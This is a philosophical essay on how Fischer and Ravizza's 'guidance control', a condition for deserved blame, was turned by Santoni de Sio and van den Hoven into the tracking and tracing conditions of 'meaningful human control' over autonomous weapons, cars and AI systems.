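# Guidance control: from a condition for deserved blame to a design requirement for systems

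## Guidance control and deserved blame

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the name "guidance control" to the control a person must have over an act to be morally responsible for it. Twenty years later, two other philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, turned this condition on persons into a requirement on whole systems of people, machines and institutions, which engineers and regulators could impose in advance. It is unclear whether the requirement is still linked to blameworthiness, whether a system that meets it leaves some person responsible, and whether a condition for judging past acts makes sense as an aim for the future. The answers depend on the original role of guidance control, which was narrower than the word "control" suggests.

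### Responsibility, blame and desert

The word "responsible" has several senses. A government's responsibility to help an ally is an obligation, and a toddler can be responsible for a broken vase merely by having caused the breakage. Guidance control belongs to another sense, which the entry *Moral Responsibility* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a relation between people and their own acts that makes it proper to hold them accountable. Philosophers disagree about what this kind of responsibility involves. On the view that P. F. Strawson made famous in 1962, a responsible person is a fit target for "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, gratitude and respect. Others think of a moral ledger on which a responsible person's acts can count as right or wrong. A third view is that a responsible person is answerable, meaning that others can legitimately demand an explanation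 of what happened. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) holds that his conditions for responsibility fit any of these views, though he and Ravizza took Strawson's as their working hypothesis.

Most of the literature is about blame rather than praise. Misplaced blame seems deeply unfair in a way that misplaced praise does not, and blame is more closely tied to freedom and desert. *Praise and Blame* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people happily praise a building or a loyal dog but could not blame either.

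Desert is what a person merits because of what they did, whatever good or harm comes of giving it to them. Randolph Clarke, in *Desert of Blame*, works this out for blaming attitudes. Resentment can fit its object or fail to, much as fear fits a tiger and does not fit one's own shadow. It fits only someone who really is blameworthy for the offence, and Clarke proposes that the facts which make resentment fitting also make it deserved. These are facts about the person's past or present conduct or character. Whether blaming would do any good is irrelevant, and so is the hypocrisy of the person doing the blaming. Clarke treats this as a matter of justice: to blame an innocent person is to do that person an injustice, however careful the blamer was about the evidence. (Philosophers who justify blame by its effects on future conduct are doing without desert in this sense.)

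David Brink and Dana Nelkin hold that wrongdoers deserve only responses that set back their interests, so a mere attitude, such as silent resentment, often does not qualify. Clarke replies that a student can deserve a C whether the grade helps, hurts or makes no difference. That seems right about grades, and it matters here because it allows blame itself to be deserved, apart from any question of punishment.

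Being responsible for an act is different from being blameworthy for it. Someone who chooses tea over coffee is responsible for the choice but deserves no blame. Fischer and Ravizza (2000) insist on this distinction in *Replies*. On their view, to be responsible for an act is to be a fit candidate for the reactive attitudes on the basis of it. Whether anyone ought, all things considered, to adopt such an attitude is a further question. They add that their book distinguishes responsible agents from non-responsible ones but leaves a theory of blameworthiness to be developed.

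### An agent's own, reasons-responsive mechanism

A person exercises guidance control over an act if and only if the act comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean just the way the act came about, for instance through ordinary practical reasoning as opposed to electrical stimulation of the brain.

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity of a decision process to recognise reasons for acting and to produce different behaviour when the reasons differ. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, reject two simple accounts of how much of this capacity responsibility requires. Strong responsiveness means that the agent would have done otherwise if there had been sufficient reason to. This is too demanding, since people who knowingly act against their better judgement would escape responsibility. Weak responsiveness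 means that there is at least one possible scenario in which the agent does otherwise for a sufficient reason, which is not demanding enough. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 and would see a price of $5 million, but not $6 million, as a sufficient reason not to buy. The buyer is weakly responsive, yet nobody could make sense of this person's grasp of reasons.

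Moderate responsiveness lies in between and has two parts, which Fischer and Ravizza set at different levels:

- **Regular receptivity.** Hold fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated. There are possible scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognises it. These scenarios form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
- **Weak reactivity.** In at least one such scenario the agent does otherwise, and does so for that reason.

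Fischer and Ravizza require only one scenario for reactivity because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can turn one reason into action can do so with any reason. Many critics reject this claim, and Fischer has since said that the theory could hold without it. The resulting threshold for persons is fairly low, and it differs from the threshold for systems.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer (2006) restates three requirements for this in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*. The agent must believe that their choices affect the world, accept that they are a fair target of reactive attitudes for how they use that power, and base these beliefs appropriately on the evidence. People normally acquire such beliefs through moral education, in a process Fischer and Ravizza call taking responsibility.

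The requirement to see oneself as a fair target is contentious. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined Phil, who decides after long reflection that determinism is true and that moral responsibility is a useful myth. Phil still deliberates and cares about others as before, but on the 1998 account he is no longer responsible for what he does, which seems strange. Fischer has said he is willing to consider dropping the requirement, and little else in the theory seems to depend on it.

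### The addict, the agoraphobic and the manipulated friend

An addict whose urge is literally irresistible, and who is not to blame for the addiction, would take the drug whatever reasons he had against it. Because there is no scenario in which he reacts to those reasons, he is not responsible for taking it. He may be responsible if he brought the addiction on himself. Fischer and Ravizza then trace his responsibility back to the earlier conduct, as they do with someone who drinks too much and then loses control.

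Mele's agoraphobic, Fred, is a harder case. Fred has not left his house in ten years and has just missed his daughter's wedding. He would have gone out if the house had been on fire, because he fears fires even more than he fears leaving. Since there is a scenario in which he recognises a reason to leave and acts on it, he meets the condition of weak reactivity. Mele thinks it wrong to hold Fred responsible. Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred is responsible, since his urge is strong but not irresistible and he differs in an important way from someone who lacks control altogether. But they would not call him blameworthy. They suggest that a finer theory of blameworthiness could take into account how extreme an incentive he needs.

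Six years later, Fischer was more accommodating. He allowed that one could raise the standard of reactivity by distinguishing "spheres of responsiveness", so that a far-fetched scenario like the fire might not count. He has also applied his original reply to a severe addict whom only some outlandish incentive would move. According to Cyr and Tognazzini (2024), in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, he has tentatively suggested that such an addict might be responsible without being blameworthy. The reply is coherent, though calling someone "responsible" in this sense gives their agency rather little credit. Anyone who uses it also accepts that blame does not follow from control.

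Scientists have secretly implanted in Judith a very strong desire to be violent, and she attacks a friend who has met her for coffee. She meets the standard of responsiveness, because she would have held back if that had been the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. Michael Bratman, another critic, thinks she is culpable because she gave in to an urge she could have resisted. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe. Judith had always abhorred violence, and she fails the standard of ownership because she has not taken responsibility for the mechanism the scientists gave her. She could do so later, and would then be responsible for what she does from that point on.

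The account is probably least secure in how it distinguishes one mechanism from another. Fred and Judith both act on strong but resistible urges, and both would respond only to something drastic. The verdicts differ because of whose mechanism it is. Fischer and Ravizza concede they have no worked-out theory of how to tell mechanisms apart. They rely on the intuition that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning with implanted inputs, and they ask readers to judge whether they have applied it consistently.

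### Control without the power to do otherwise

None of this requires that the agent could have done something else. Fischer calls that ability regulative control and uses a driving example to distinguish it from guidance control. A driver deliberately and carefully turns right. Unknown to him, the steering is broken, and any attempt to turn elsewhere would have sent the car right along the same path. He makes no such attempt, so the fault never comes into play. He guides the car to the right, unlike a driver who jerks the wheel while sneezing, but he could not have made it go left.

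He could at least have tried to. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described cases in which a person could not even have tried. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, and will interfere with Jones's deliberation at the first sign that Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides to perform the act for reasons of his own, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible, since Black played no part in what happened.

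Critics have raised a dilemma about the sign. If the sign guarantees what Jones will do because determinism holds, philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility will not grant that Jones is responsible. If determinism does not hold, Jones may have had an alternative after all. Defenders have replied with more elaborate cases, and Fischer points to arguments for the same conclusion that do not use Frankfurt's examples. The dispute is still open, but the examples explain why Fischer and Ravizza apply their test to the mechanism. Jones himself is not responsive to reasons, because with Black standing by he would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had. But he actually acted from ordinary deliberation, which, without interference, could have led to a different act given good reason for one. Possible scenarios help to describe this actual process, much as calling a glass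 fragile describes the glass even if nobody ever drops it.

Christopher Franklin objects that this in effect brings back the power to do otherwise, because people act through their mechanisms and so can do whatever their mechanisms can do. Cyr and Tognazzini reply that something can be possible for a person who lacks the ability to do it. A bad golfer, for example, might hit a hole in one without having the ability to do so. This reply blocks Franklin's inference, but it raises the question of why a possibility that falls short of an ability should matter to deserved blame.

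### What else deserved blame takes

Guidance control is the control condition on moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists accept at least two core conditions, one of which is control. Another, the epistemic condition, concerns what the agent knew or was in a position to know. The usual view, which Fischer and Ravizza share, treats the two as separate, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list some philosophers who treat the epistemic condition as part of control and others who deny that there is a distinctive epistemic condition. Fischer once described guidance control as "the freedom-relevant condition necessary and sufficient for moral responsibility". He means that responsibility requires no further freedom, but he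 still accepts the epistemic condition in the same essay.

Blameworthiness takes more again. A person is blameworthy for an act when all of the following hold:

1. The act was wrong or bad.
2. The person had guidance control over it, or over earlier conduct to which responsibility for it traces back.
3. The person had adequate knowledge.
4. The person has no excuse.

A justification defeats the first of these because the agent caused the injury but had good enough reasons to make doing so permissible. Someone who flips a light switch and sets off an explosion that nobody could have expected lacks the required knowledge. Such ignorance is also a standard excuse, so the last two items overlap. An excuse shows that the agent did not disregard the victim, and it does not change the agent's general standing as a responsible person. An exemption removes that standing, at least for a time. Small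 children are exempt, and so, for Strawson, are people who wholly lack moral sense, because nobody can reasonably demand better behaviour of them. Fischer and Ravizza also exclude people who wholly lack moral sense, since they require agents to be receptive to some *moral* reasons.

All four conditions concern something already done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that nearly every theorist of the epistemic condition likewise takes praise and blame to concern past conduct.

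Guidance control was never sufficient for deserved blame, because people also exercise it over kind acts, trivial acts and harmful acts done in innocent ignorance. A case in which guidance control is present and nobody deserves blame therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the term changed its meaning when it was applied to systems.

### An agent who cannot see the reason

Todd and Tognazzini argue that the account goes wrong even as an account of control. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. Your pain is a reason not to slap you, but Tony cannot recognise it as one in any possible scenario where the same kind of mechanism operates. He does recognise everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, including Jessica's and Brian's, and in at least one scenario he refrains from slapping Jessica for that reason. His mechanism therefore seems to be regularly receptive and weakly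 reactive. On the account, he has guidance control over slapping you, yet it still seems unfair to blame him.

Denying that a pattern of recognition with such gaps is understandable would have two implications that look wrong. Tony would lack guidance control whenever this mechanism operates, and he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, though he sees perfectly well why he should not.

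Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. First, Fischer and Ravizza could claim that receptivity is also all of a piece, which would make Tony impossible. But many critics already dislike that kind of claim, and it is even less plausible for receptivity because people do seem to have blind spots. A milder version says that whoever can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. This handles the Tony of the example but fails for a Tony who is blind to pain as such and responsive to everything else. The repair they prefer adds the condition that, in some possible scenario with the same mechanism and the same sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises *that* reason.

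This seems the right fix, because it leaves the rest of the theory unchanged and ties the test to the situation in which the person acted. Fischer and Ravizza could instead reply, as they did about Fred, that Tony is responsible but not blameworthy. That reply is less convincing here, because Fred knows that his daughter's wedding is a reason to go out, whereas Tony has no access to the one consideration that made his act wrong.

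### Can a capacity in other possible worlds justify blame?

Nicole Vincent raises a more basic objection. She is sympathetic to Fischer's project and accepts that his analysis captures a real sense of the word "capacity", but she argues that it is not the sense needed to justify blame. Under Fischer's test, we hold the mechanism fixed as it is at the moment of action and consider how it would behave in other possible worlds. If the agent does the right thing in one of them, the mechanism has a general capacity to respond properly, and the agent is to blame for not having used it. Vincent doubts that this can justify resentment, let alone retributive punishment. A mechanism's behavior in another possible world may define a disposition, but it does not yet explain why a person in this world deserves to suffer for what they did.

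Vincent proposes to test whether the mechanism responds to reasons often enough in the actual world over a span of time, instead of looking across possible worlds at a single moment. Suppose two people each snap at a colleague. One has kept calm under similar provocation nineteen times out of twenty, and the other never has. Both satisfy weak reactivity if there is some scenario in which each holds back, but only the first clearly has the capacity on Vincent's test. She leaves the length of the span open and presents the proposal as a sketch that can fit into the rest of Fischer's theory.

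Her version deals better with Fred, whose ten years indoors are a very clear record of not responding. It doesn't obviously help with Tony, who responds to almost everyone's pain almost all the time. It also has trouble with new mechanisms and first occasions, where there is no record. A defender of Fischer could add that a good record is only *evidence* of a capacity, and that evidence that the agent responded last week does little to reassure someone who doubts whether the agent could have responded today.

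Fischer and Ravizza also have a partial answer in their own text, since they never offered a theory of blameworthiness. The answer is only partial because they understand responsibility as being a fit target for attitudes like resentment, and in the *Replies* they tie those attitudes to people deserving certain responses. If the control condition is too weak to make someone a fit target, a later theory of blameworthiness cannot simply adopt it. Vincent's objection seems strongest against weak reactivity, which a single remote scenario is enough to establish. It has less force against the general approach of testing a capacity by asking what would happen if the reasons were different, and Fischer's "spheres of responsiveness" would answer part of the objection.

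If Vincent is nevertheless right, guidance control as Fischer and Ravizza defined it did not secure deserved blame even for persons, even when combined with wrongdoing, knowledge and the absence of excuse. In that case, the concept did not lose desert when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied it to systems. The fair comparison would be with the repaired condition, to see whether a requirement on systems can do for blame what responsiveness over time does. If Vincent is wrong, guidance control is one of several conditions for deserved blame. A later use of the concept then gives up desert only if it drops that condition or no longer requires it to be met by the same person who did wrong, had the knowledge and lacked an excuse.

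## How a condition on persons became a requirement on systems

Autonomous weapons prompted the move from a condition on persons to a requirement on systems. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Critics objected that robots could not make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as that between combatants and civilians. Some thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who lives and dies. Others worried that there would be nobody to hold responsible for a war crime or a fatal accident. Campaigners and diplomats condensed these objections into a demand for "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In the group's formulation, humans rather than algorithms should remain "in control of, and thus morally responsible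 for" decisions about lethal force. The word "thus" implies that responsibility follows from control, which a theory of control would have to show.

The demand for meaningful human control was popular, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. But *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and so could not derive regulations or design guidelines from it. Some scholars thought a human had to decide on each attack shortly before it happened. Another thought that commanders who followed NATO's targeting procedures kept enough control even if no human took part in the attack.

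Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with cases that should not count as "meaningful" control. A soldier who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is present but controls very little. Someone whose intentional acts make a real difference may also lack control if they cannot respond appropriately under the circumstances or do not understand what the machine can do. A state also cannot simply declare somebody responsible. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and punishing a person who lacked them would be unfair and hard to defend in court.

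### Choosing a theory and extending the mechanism

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their account of control from the debate about free will, and chose it partly by elimination. Libertarians ground responsibility in a special human power to escape causal influence, which suggests that nobody is responsible for a decision handed to a machine. Free will sceptics hold that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume counted an act as free if it flowed from the person's own desires, but many acts of people with serious mental disorders also meet that condition. Present-day compatibilists require a capacity for rational control, which they hold people can have even if their acts have ordinary causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopted one of these present-day accounts, guidance control, "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility".

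A libertarian could hold the commander responsible for exercising the special power when deciding to deploy the weapon. But guidance control has a practical advantage, because Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism behind an act rather than the person. One can ask whether a mechanism would behave differently given different reasons without first deciding whether it has a mind.

The 1998 theory was about mechanisms inside a single human mind. To apply it to weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven appeal to philosophers and cognitive scientists who think the mind extends into the body and its surroundings. They argue that if autonomous systems are part of the mechanisms through which people act, then the conditions for guidance control can also cover actions people carry out through machines. Their example of a coin toss makes this plausible. Someone who consciously settles an important matter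 by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin and has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the result.

The rest of the argument depends on this "if", and the paper gives little support for it. One person uses the coin for a single decision, whereas a drone's targeting software is built by many people and used by others. It is unclear whose mechanism the software belongs to, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory doesn't help, since they concede that they have no worked-out way of telling mechanisms apart even within one person.

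### The tracking condition

The adaptation of reasons-responsiveness to systems drew on Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts. Suppose a viewer sees Federer about to win the Wimbledon final, switches off, and concludes that Federer is champion. Unknown to the viewer, rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Federer then wins this year's final. The viewer's belief is true and justified but not knowledge, because the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost.

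Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a system that a soldier uses to find out whether children are present at a target:

1. If children were not present, the system would not register them as present.
2. If children were present, the system would register them as present.

Both conditionals concern what would happen, so a good record does not settle whether they are true. In a well-known case, a classifier told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Whether a device tracks something can also depend on who is using it. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the bias, but not for one that doesn't.

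The system must track moral reasons as well as facts, so that its behaviour changes if the reasons change. For example, if the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives rather than children, an attack might become permissible, and the system should be able to take account of that.

Under the resulting definition, the **tracking condition**, a decision-making system is under meaningful human control only if it is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The condition applies however many models, devices or layers of software separate a human from the final effects. The paper compares a system that fails the condition to a person acting under a phobia or a potent drug, whose mind causes the behaviour without rationally controlling it. The definition does not specify which humans' reasons are relevant.

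The 2018 definition of meaningful human control requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Guidance control has no such requirement, since a person can have it whether or not anyone can show that they do. Under the 2018 definition, a weapon that responded perfectly to every relevant reason would still be outside meaningful human control if nobody could verify that it did. Requiring verification makes little sense as a condition for deserving blame, but it makes good sense if somebody has to decide, on the evidence, whether to let the weapon be used. The 2018 paper does not explain who must do the verifying or to what standard.

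### The tracing condition

The tracing condition takes its name and its content from different parts of the theory of responsibility. The name comes from cases such as a drinker who later loses control, where tracing links one person's acts at two different times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven needed a version that covers many people and the machines that act between them.

They illustrate it with the example of a pilot. Modern airliners carry collision avoidance systems that steer the aircraft away in a split-second emergency, though the pilot can override them. Before flying, the pilot has a duty to check that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to the neglect. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if the fault is theirs, responsibility may trace back to them.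 They infer from this example that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

The content of the condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. The **tracing condition** is that at least one human being involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and the effects its use may have in the world, and
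- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

The same person has to satisfy both clauses. Suppose the programmers know the machine's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the machine can do. The system then fails the condition, and the authors call the result a responsibility gap.

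This is weaker than the ownership requirement it replaces. People no longer have to see themselves as fair targets of reactive attitudes, or to base such beliefs on the evidence. They only have to be *in a position* to understand that others may react. Mele's Phil, who regards moral responsibility as a useful myth, fails the ownership requirement but could satisfy the tracing condition. Elsewhere, however, the paper sets a stricter standard than its definition does. It says that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, and that there must be people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent harm.

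### Conditions that engineers can design for

Guidance control is an analysis of when people are responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted their own analysis to guide engineers as well, so they relied on value-sensitive design, an approach to building moral values into technology. They took from it the idea that moral constraints should shape a technology during its design, when they can still make a difference, instead of fuelling debate once it is in place. They also took the idea that these constraints should be stated in a form that someone can design for, such as software requirements.

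To turn the analysis into a requirement, we need a premise about what people ought to do. That premise is the political principle that states and companies ought to keep autonomous systems under meaningful human control. A system is under such control only if it satisfies the tracking and tracing conditions, so those who build and deploy autonomous systems ought to make sure the systems satisfy both.

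This involves more than the machine. The authors suggest that a car that cannot safely interact with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if road planners give it a separate lane. Satisfying the tracing condition may require new training and licensing, and research on whether human drivers are able and motivated to take over when necessary. A comparable change to a person's surroundings would not work. The agoraphobic Fred, for example, would not become more responsive to reasons for going out if his family ensured that he never had any.

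### Five changes

| | Guidance control | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | One person's mechanism | A whole system of people, machines and institutions |
| Time of assessment | After an act | Before any act |
| Force | A truth condition for a judgement | A property that someone must bring about |
| Purpose | Fairness to the person blamed | Protection of people exposed to harm |
| Threshold | Regular recognition of reasons, with a reaction in at least one possible scenario | Enough responsiveness for the task and setting |

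On the 1998 account, one person owns the mechanism, responds to reasons through it and is responsible for the act. In the 2018 version, the system responds to reasons and at least one human has the right understanding, but that human need not be the one whose reasons the system tracks. A car might track the reasons of a traffic authority while the only person who satisfies the tracing condition works for the manufacturer.

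A system is hard to assess before deployment because there is no act to examine. Fischer and Ravizza begin with an act and hold fixed the kind of mechanism that produced it, but testers have to choose which situations to consider. They cannot apply Todd and Tognazzini's repaired test, because it concerns the reason actually present, and nobody yet knows which reason that will be. A design requirement therefore has to cover every important reason the system is likely to meet, or limit where the system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still make judgements after the event, as when they call a commander culpable for knowingly using a crude weapon in an unlawful attack.

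Failing a condition has different consequences for persons and systems. An addict with an irresistible urge lacks guidance control, so he is not responsible for taking the drug, but he breaches no duty by lacking it. If a weapon fails the tracking condition, someone ought to redesign it, confine it or leave it unused. The logical form also changes, because Fischer and Ravizza's conditions are necessary and sufficient for guidance control, whereas the 2018 conditions are only necessary for meaningful human control. An engineer who has satisfied both 2018 conditions cannot yet conclude that the system is under meaningful human control.

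The purposes differ partly in emphasis, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also object to punishing people who lacked control. But they add that tracing is "not only" for finding someone to blame after an accident. It should also ensure that there are people who will act to prevent one. These purposes can require different things. A person who could have responded to a good reason but didn't is the standard example of someone who deserves blame, so a condition for deserved blame has to allow for such failures, while a requirement meant to protect pedestrians has to make them rare.

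### How much responsiveness is enough

This difference in purpose also explains the difference in threshold. Fischer and Ravizza require the agent to recognize reasons in a pattern that makes sense to a third party who knows the agent's values and beliefs. Their requirement for reactivity is much weaker, since the agent has to react in only one possible scenario. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, call this "a fairly low standard". Michael McKenna has suggested requiring more than one such scenario. Coates and Swenson treat responsibility as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how similar the nearest scenario in which the agent responds is to the actual world. Neither proposal requires a minimum success rate.

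Suppose engineers put a car through 100 tests, in each of which a pedestrian steps into the road and the car has time to stop. Its software detects 95 of the pedestrians and misses the other five in thick fog, which is an understandable pattern. The car brakes in only one test, and does so because of the pedestrian. If we set aside whether software can recognise a moral reason at all, this car meets the 1998 threshold. It would meet it even if it braked in none of the tests, as long as it would have braked in some other possible scenario.

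Let *k* be the number of cases, out of *N*, in which the car brakes for the pedestrian. One success is enough to show weak reactivity, so the test is *k* ≥ 1. A safety requirement sets a minimum rate *t*, so the test is *k*/*N* ≥ *t*. With *k* = 1 and *N* = 100, the car passes the first test and fails the second for any *t* above 1%. Even a rate of 99% would be poor for brakes, because a fleet that met 10,000 such pedestrians would fail to brake for about 100 of them.

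None of this is an objection to Fischer and Ravizza's threshold for persons. Someone who ignores 99 good reasons out of 100, but could have acted on every one of them, seems a good candidate for blame. Fischer and Ravizza count a single scenario as enough because they claim that reactivity is "all of a piece". That claim is contested for people and plainly false for machines, since a car that brakes for a pedestrian in daylight may be unable to brake for one at dusk. A requirement on systems therefore needs a higher threshold, whatever the right one for persons is.

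Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raised the threshold for guidance control before they applied it to machines. In their 2018 summary, the agent must be able to recognise strong reasons and act on them "in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances", whereas the original theory requires only recognition to be broad. They count an agoraphobic as insufficiently responsive because his phobia makes it "extremely difficult" for him to go out and help someone. Fischer and Ravizza said the opposite about Fred. This example conflicts with a reading that would reconcile the summary with the original through the "all of a piece" claim, on the grounds that a mechanism that can react to every reason can react in a broad range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven neither mention that claim nor comment on their departure from the original. The change may well be an improvement, since it brings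 the standard closer to the one Vincent proposed for persons.

The authors don't fix how reliably a system must respond to reasons. They require "a reasonable threshold" and tracking reasons on a sufficient number of occasions, both of which depend on the setting. A robot in a hospital should respond more reliably to signs of distress than one in a shop, and an automated car should always obey all traffic rules. A high success rate alone would not be enough, because the wolf classifier had a perfect one, so the system also has to succeed across varied conditions.

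### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers generally repeat the two conditions as conditions on a system, but they often alter them in passing. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply them to AI agents. They say a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would change were the reason different, and they drop the words "demonstrably and verifiably". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) keeps those words and adapts the conditions to scientific research, but treats the conditions as jointly sufficient. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving study, defines tracing as the ability to trace *responsibility* to at least one human, whereas the 2018 definition refers to a human's understanding. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines tracking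 in terms of the reasons or expectations of the people a system affects. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, uses the framework to decide who counts as the author of a work made with AI, and objects that an artist's reasons often form during the work, so the system may have no settled reasons to track beforehand.

Two restatements go further. Liu and Xu make "human controllability" a prerequisite for future AI systems and include the traceability of responsibility in the idea of control. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) writes that meaningful human control "reconceptualises responsibility as a property of sociotechnical systems".

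The 2018 text gives this last claim only limited support. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that whether we can legitimately hold someone responsible depends partly on that person's place in a recognised structure of duties, and that a system needs suitable social and legal rules if it is to prevent responsibility gaps. This makes a person's responsibility depend on features of the system, but it no more makes the system responsible than a badly lit road becomes responsible for a crash because the darkness partly excuses the driver. In the 2018 paper, control becomes a property of systems, while responsibility stays with human beings. Longo may not disagree, since a definition elsewhere in the same study applies the phrase to meaningful human control itself, and Longo later assigns separate responsibilities to engineers, operators and commanders.

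Longo's version of tracing departs further, because a "human or institution" can satisfy it. If an organisation's collective understanding is enough, a system can comply even though no individual understands both the machine and their own exposure to blame. The programmers and commanders who each had half of the required understanding could then satisfy the condition together, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described their case as a responsibility gap.

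## Whose reasons a system tracks, and what that says about who is responsible

The tracking condition leaves open which humans' reasons a system must respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that nobody could settle this in advance, because the answer depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. In later work with Giulio Mecacci and Simeon Calvert, Santoni de Sio has used tracking to work out who is responsible. Roughly, people control a system to the extent that it follows their reasons, and they share responsibility for what it does, even if they are nowhere near it. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) write that an engineer who developed a car's software, or a policymaker who regulated it, might exercise control over the car's behaviour and so be partly responsible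 for it.

If this is right, tracking helps to connect an outcome with a responsible person, much as reasons-responsiveness did in the original theory. Mecacci and colleagues add that the people whose reasons the system follows must also know enough about it and be aware of their own responsibility, and that designers should ensure the system never responds to anyone who lacks this knowledge or awareness. This requirement fixes a weakness in the 2018 definition, which does not require the same person to satisfy both of its conditions.

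### Proximal and distal reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, point out that many of a driver's reasons could explain why her car steers right: she intends to leave the motorway, wants to go home, plans to go to bed early, and hopes to do well at work. They arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely each bears on what the system does. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are simple and usually close in time to the behaviour. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, are more general, and people can carry them out in many ways. Only the order of reasons on the scale matters, so an operator on Earth who means to steer a Mars rover around a crater has a proximal reason even though the rover turns about 14 minutes later.

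The distinction between proximal and distal reasons comes from the philosophy of action, where Michael Bratman and others used it to relate immediate intentions to longer-term plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add laws and social norms at the distal end. Their scale ranks people as well as reasons, since drivers typically have more proximal reasons and governments more distal ones.

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry, killing the driver. The car was responsive to his proximal reasons, because it would have slowed down if he had braked. But it did not respond to his plan to arrive safely, because its sensors failed to recognise the lorry and it did not come to a gradual stop when he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that a car can respond to the driver's steering and braking without being under meaningful human control.

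Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018), in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, use the same distinction to assign responsibility. In their example, the leader of a convoy of partly automated trucks bound for Rotterdam secretly decides to skip the usual exit. Some of the drivers behind notice in time and take the wheel. The others follow the leader, end up stuck in a provincial town, and are fired by their boss. Calvert and colleagues think the boss has misjudged these drivers. Each truck would have responded if its driver had turned the wheel, but its designers had made it follow the leader rather than its own driver's plan to reach Rotterdam. The stranded drivers therefore lacked meaningful human control and might not be fully responsible. The leader did have control of the convoy, because the whole convoy followed the leader's reasons.

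That verdict is plausible, but the same reasoning works less well for the zebra crossing that Mecacci and colleagues use to illustrate their design, where the traffic system gives priority to the reasons of a pedestrian who is crossing lawfully. Suppose a car brakes for her and a van runs into the back of it. The car has tracked her reasons, yet it would be strange to hold her even partly responsible for the collision, because a system can track someone's reasons to protect them without putting them in charge. The proviso about knowledge might exclude her, since she probably knows little about automated cars. But Mecacci and colleagues leave open whether pedestrians can be suitable controllers, and they suggest educating them to deal with mixed traffic. However much she learned about the cars, she would still not be responsible for the collision.

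### The addict's reasons

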